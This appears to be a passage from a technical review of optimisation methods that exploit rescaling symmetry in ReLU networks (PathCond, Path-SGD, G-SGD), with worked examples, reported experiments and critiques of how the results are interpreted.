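This comes from a standard measure of how far a matrix is from the identity, based on its trace and determinant. The objective is convex in the logarithms of the H rescaling factors. PathCond computes the diagonal of G with one backward pass and then adjusts one neuron at a time, solving a quadratic equation for each. Ten rounds of this took between 22 and 103 percent of the time of one pass through the training data. (The printed pseudocode multiplies each parameter by 1/dₖ² instead of dₖ, which doesn't match the derivation.)

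The derivation assumes that G is invertible, but G is never invertible for a network with hidden neurons because it sends every rescaling direction to zero. *Path-conditioned training* notes that G is generally not invertible and uses the formula anyway, which changes the answer in the one-neuron example. After rescaling (3, 4, 1, 2) by c, the eigenvalues of M are 4/c², 4/c² and 4/c² + 26c². They become equal only as c approaches zero, so a criterion using only the D − H nonzero eigenvalues of G would have no minimum. The formula with all D parameters gives c ≈ 0.63, which makes the incoming length (with the bias) equal to the outgoing length. The eigenvalues of M are then 10.2, 10.2 and 20.4, closer together than the original 4, 4 and 30.

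The first experiments trained fully connected networks with two to eight hidden layers of 500 neurons on CIFAR-10. With PathCond, the networks reached 99 percent training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer passes through the data. The gain was largest for the network with three hidden layers, which has 2,042,510 parameters and 1,500 hidden neurons. A convolutional network reached 80 percent test accuracy with PathCond, compared with 77 percent with either ordinary initialization or a method that rebalances the weights at every step.

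These results are for a learning rate of 0.001. At higher rates, PathCond performed only about as well as the alternatives, which suggests that part of its benefit comes from correcting step sizes that were too small. The fully connected networks also used batch normalisation, so the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector doesn't affect its output. That length does determine how much a training step changes the vector's direction.

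PathCond should help most when the Gₖₖ differ widely, which happens when layers have very different widths or the initial weights are small. As expected, in experiments with autoencoders on MNIST, PathCond lowered the final training loss more as the layers narrowed more sharply towards the middle.

### Dimension or geometry

PathCond trains all D parameters with ordinary SGD, so a lower dimension can't explain its gains. It also can't explain the harm from unbalanced starts in the Path-SGD experiments, because the balanced and unbalanced networks had the same architecture and computed the same function at the start. They differed in how far a gradient step moved each path product.

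G-SGD trains only D − H numbers, and ordinary gradient flow also stays on a surface of dimension D − H because it conserves H quantities. Meng and colleagues compared G-SGD with Path-SGD on networks with five hidden layers of 64 neurons, and G-SGD did better on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Path-SGD doesn't depend on the scales either, so both methods effectively move through the same reduced space but differ in how they measure steps.

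The choice of basis paths affects how a G-SGD step changes the function, even though the number of coordinates stays the same. In the network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs, let the path products be v₁ = 10, v₂ = 14, v₃ = 15 and v₄ = 21, and suppose that only lowering v₄ would reduce the loss. If the basis consists of the paths for v₂, v₃ and v₄, a small step lowers v₄ and leaves v₂ and v₃ unchanged. If it consists of the paths for v₁, v₂ and v₃, then v₄ = v₂v₃/v₁, and the step raises v₁ and lowers v₂ and v₃.

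The main evidence for an effect of dimension is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues varied H/D, the fraction of dimensions that rescaling removes. They trained networks with 49 inputs, two equally wide hidden layers and 10 outputs on shrunken Fashion-MNIST images. As the width rose from 8 to 1,024, H/D fell from 3.0 to 0.18 percent. (Their appendix gives half these values because it counts only one hidden layer's neurons.) G-SGD had lower training loss and test error than SGD at every width, and its advantage gradually narrowed as H/D fell.

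Width affects more than H/D, though. Wider networks usually fit the data better, which leaves less room for improvement, and width also changes how strongly each weight affects the path products. The results for the 34-layer networks don't fit the explanation well either. A standard ResNet-34 has 21,797,672 parameters and 8,512 hidden feature maps, so rescaling removes at most 0.04 percent of its dimensions. If the plain network had similar widths, its H/D was lower than that of any of the Fashion-MNIST networks, yet its error on CIFAR-100 fell by 5.67 points.

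A better test would fix one outgoing weight of each hidden neuron and train the remaining D − H parameters with ordinary SGD. This would remove as many dimensions as G-SGD does but still take gradient steps in the weights. Meng and colleagues did not report this comparison.
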